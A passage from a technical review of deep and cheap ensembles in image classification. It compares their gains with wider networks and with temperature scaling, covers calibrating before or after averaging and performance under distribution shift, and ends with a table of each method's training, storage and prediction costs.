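They also compared, image by image, how much the ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and the wider network with matching Brier scores improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the ensemble and the wider network mostly helped with the same images. Two ensembles with matching performance, or two such single networks, were about as similar to each other as the ensemble was to the wider network.

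### What the finding covers

Abe and colleagues matched the two models on performance but not on the resources they use, so their comparison doesn't show which needs fewer. They acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and that the choice may come down to performance within a fixed budget. The experiments on splitting a budget are relevant to that choice, and the ensembles often did better in them.

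Zamyatin and colleagues cite *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* for the view that scaling and ensembling have fundamentally different advantages at equal parameter budgets. Better performance for the same number of parameters is still compatible with Abe and colleagues' finding, because an ensemble can use parameters more efficiently without gaining a kind of robustness that a single network lacks.

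On ordinary images, as under shift, the wide ResNet-50 of Havasi and colleagues was slightly more accurate than the deep ensemble (77.9% against 77.5%) but had a worse NLL (0.938 against 0.877). This apparent counterexample therefore fits the claim that performance on ordinary data predicts performance under shift, provided one compares the same measure. It also shows how much the choice of larger network matters, since a network that matches an ensemble's accuracy may still give worse probabilities.

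The evidence on calibration is the least settled. Abe and colleagues found little relation between a single network's ECE on ordinary and on shifted data, so ECE could not support the same argument. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had a somewhat better ECE than expected from their results on ordinary data. Abe and colleagues instead used a related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and by that measure ensembles had no special advantage. Under strong artificial corruption, single networks also departed from the usual trend, although the results of ensembles and single networks still overlapped.

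Their shifted test sets contain only classes the networks had learned, so the finding does not cover unknown classes, where deep ensembles have also done well.

According to the main text, the result extends to dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO, but the appendix lists only dropout and MIMO models (two dropout and ten MIMO for ImageNet, and three of each for CIFAR-10). These followed the same trend as ordinary networks. For BatchEnsemble, the results of Havasi and colleagues allow a rough check. Its NLL on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (0.143) was between those of MIMO (0.123) and TreeNet (0.158), but its NLL on corrupted images (1.020) was worse than either (0.927 and 0.969). The single network and TreeNet also differed by 0.081 on corrupted images despite having almost equal NLLs on ordinary ones, so BatchEnsemble's worse result on corrupted images could be normal scatter.

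If disagreement among members offers no separate protection against shift, a cheap ensemble does not need to fully reproduce a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty. Its members must still differ, but their differences matter only as far as they improve the prediction. A cheap ensemble is also harder to justify if it does no better than a larger or longer-trained network with the same budget. Anyone who uses disagreement as a warning of shift should check that it adds information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

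### What one fitted number can do

Temperature scaling is the cheapest rival of all. Dividing the output scores by a temperature τ has the same effect as raising each predicted probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_c^{(\tau)}=\frac{p_c^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature τ above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) tried 100 values and kept the one with the lowest NLL on a validation set, which had only 50 images in some experiments. This requires no further training of the network and adds almost no time to prediction.

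Temperature scaling of a single network never changes the predicted class, so it cannot provide the accuracy gain of an ensemble. It only corrects confidence, and because the same temperature applies to every image, one fitted on ordinary images may correct too little under shift. Rahaman and Thiery measured how far CIFAR-10 test images were from the training images, using features that another network had learned without labels. They found that the further away an image was, the more the predictions tended towards overconfidence.

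The severity 5 results of Zamyatin and colleagues suggest that a temperature suited to ordinary images corrects too little on corrupted ones. The single network's accuracy was 94.1% on ordinary images and 55.8% on corrupted ones. Assuming that it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97.5% and 88%, respectively. If we treat each average as one prediction between two classes, a temperature of about 1.3 corrects the confidence on ordinary images. The same temperature lowers confidence on corrupted images only to about 82%, still 26 points too high. Correcting that would take a temperature of almost 9.

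This helps explain why temperature scaling gave only part of the deep ensemble's NLL gain in the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues. Temperature scaling divides every image's logits by the same number, whereas an ensemble lowers its confidence most on images where its members disagree, which are more common under shift.

### Average first or calibrate first?

Temperature scaling also works on ensembles, but the order of scaling and averaging matters. Suppose two well-calibrated members are each 80% sure that an image shows a ship. If they have independent evidence and ships are as likely as the alternative, the true probability is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%. Averaging their predictions still gives 80%, so the ensemble is underconfident.

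Rahaman and Thiery prove a general version for two classes. They define a score, DC, that is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For K members with equal weights,

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{DC}(p_i)-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-p_j)^2\right]$$

The last term grows as the members become more different. Their results for ordinary CIFAR-100 images show that averaging helps overconfident members but harms calibrated ones:

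| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 70.8 | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Individual networks, scaled | 70.8 | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble, no scaling | 78.4 | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Ensemble, members scaled before averaging | 78.4 | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4 | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Calibrating each member before averaging more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, while fitting one temperature after averaging gave the best ensemble. Cheap ensembles can become underconfident too. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup, which blends images and their labels, and found that averaging raised ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.049 to 0.091 for dropout and from 0.033 to 0.055 for SWAG.

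Fitting the temperature to the ensemble's final prediction matters most. Rahaman and Thiery obtained similar results when they applied one shared temperature to all members before averaging, as long as they chose it to make the averaged prediction fit the validation data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt confirm this, but point out that scaling before averaging can change the predicted class. For example, if one member gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.99 and two others give it 0.3, the average is 0.53 and the ensemble predicts the first class. A very low temperature pushes these probabilities close to 1, 0 and 0, so the average falls to about 0.33 and the ensemble predicts the second class.

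The advice to average the members before temperature scaling is less reliable under shift. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature after averaging was below 1, so scaling made the ensemble more confident. This improves calibration on ordinary images but could worsen it on corrupted ones, where deep ensembles are often still overconfident. Calibrating the members first leaves the ensemble underconfident on ordinary images, which becomes useful once accuracy falls. This would explain why Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling the members first gave better calibration on shifted data.

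Rahaman and Thiery averaged the members' predictions before temperature scaling, which lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.151 to 0.017 on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. But they had trained these networks on only 1,000 images with mixup, which tends to make networks underconfident. Even on the noisy images, the unscaled ensemble had a higher ECE than its members, so raising its confidence helped. Raising the confidence of an ensemble that is overconfident under shift would make its calibration worse. If some labelled images from the new conditions are available, fitting the temperature on them avoids guessing how to adjust the ensemble's confidence, and a few dozen may be enough.

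Temperature scaling is not always reliable on other kinds of data either. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that averaging improved calibration more consistently than temperature scaling. Scaling after averaging helped only in some cases, and on a dataset of crack paths, scaling before averaging was much worse than not scaling at all.

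*JUCAL* (2026) fits a temperature to adjust the members' own uncertainty and a second number to adjust the differences between them. An ensemble could then stay confident where its members agree and become more cautious where they differ, which a single temperature cannot do. This would probably do little for a cheap ensemble whose members hardly differ, since the second number would have little to adjust.

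### Matching the method to the budget

The table below gives each method's resource use as a multiple of one full network's. Ensembles have four members unless otherwise noted, and storage includes only weights. The training figures for the thin ensemble and MIMO, and the storage figure for TreeNet, are calculated from the published designs. Of the ensembles here, only the thin ensemble comes close to one network's figures in all three columns, but its results under shift come from CIFAR alone.

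| Method | Training | Storage | Prediction | Budget it relieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | all three |
| Thin ensemble | about 1 | about 1 | 1.3 | all three |
| Packed ensemble, ResNet-50 | 2.3 | 0.5–0.7 on CIFAR, 2.3 on ImageNet | 1.7 | storage and prediction, training less so |
| MIMO, 3 members on CIFAR | about 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | storage and prediction |
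| BatchEnsemble | 1.5 with split batches, 4.1 with repeated ones | 1.0–1.1 | up to 4.0 | storage, and time on underused hardware |
| TreeNet, 3 members on CIFAR | not reported | about 2.5 | 1.5 | prediction |
| Snapshot ensemble, 5 members | 1 | 5 | 5 | training |
| LoRA-Ensemble or Singular Value Ensemble | one fine-tuning run per member | slightly more than 1 | one pass per member | storage |
| Deep ensemble | 4–5 | 4 | 4 | none |
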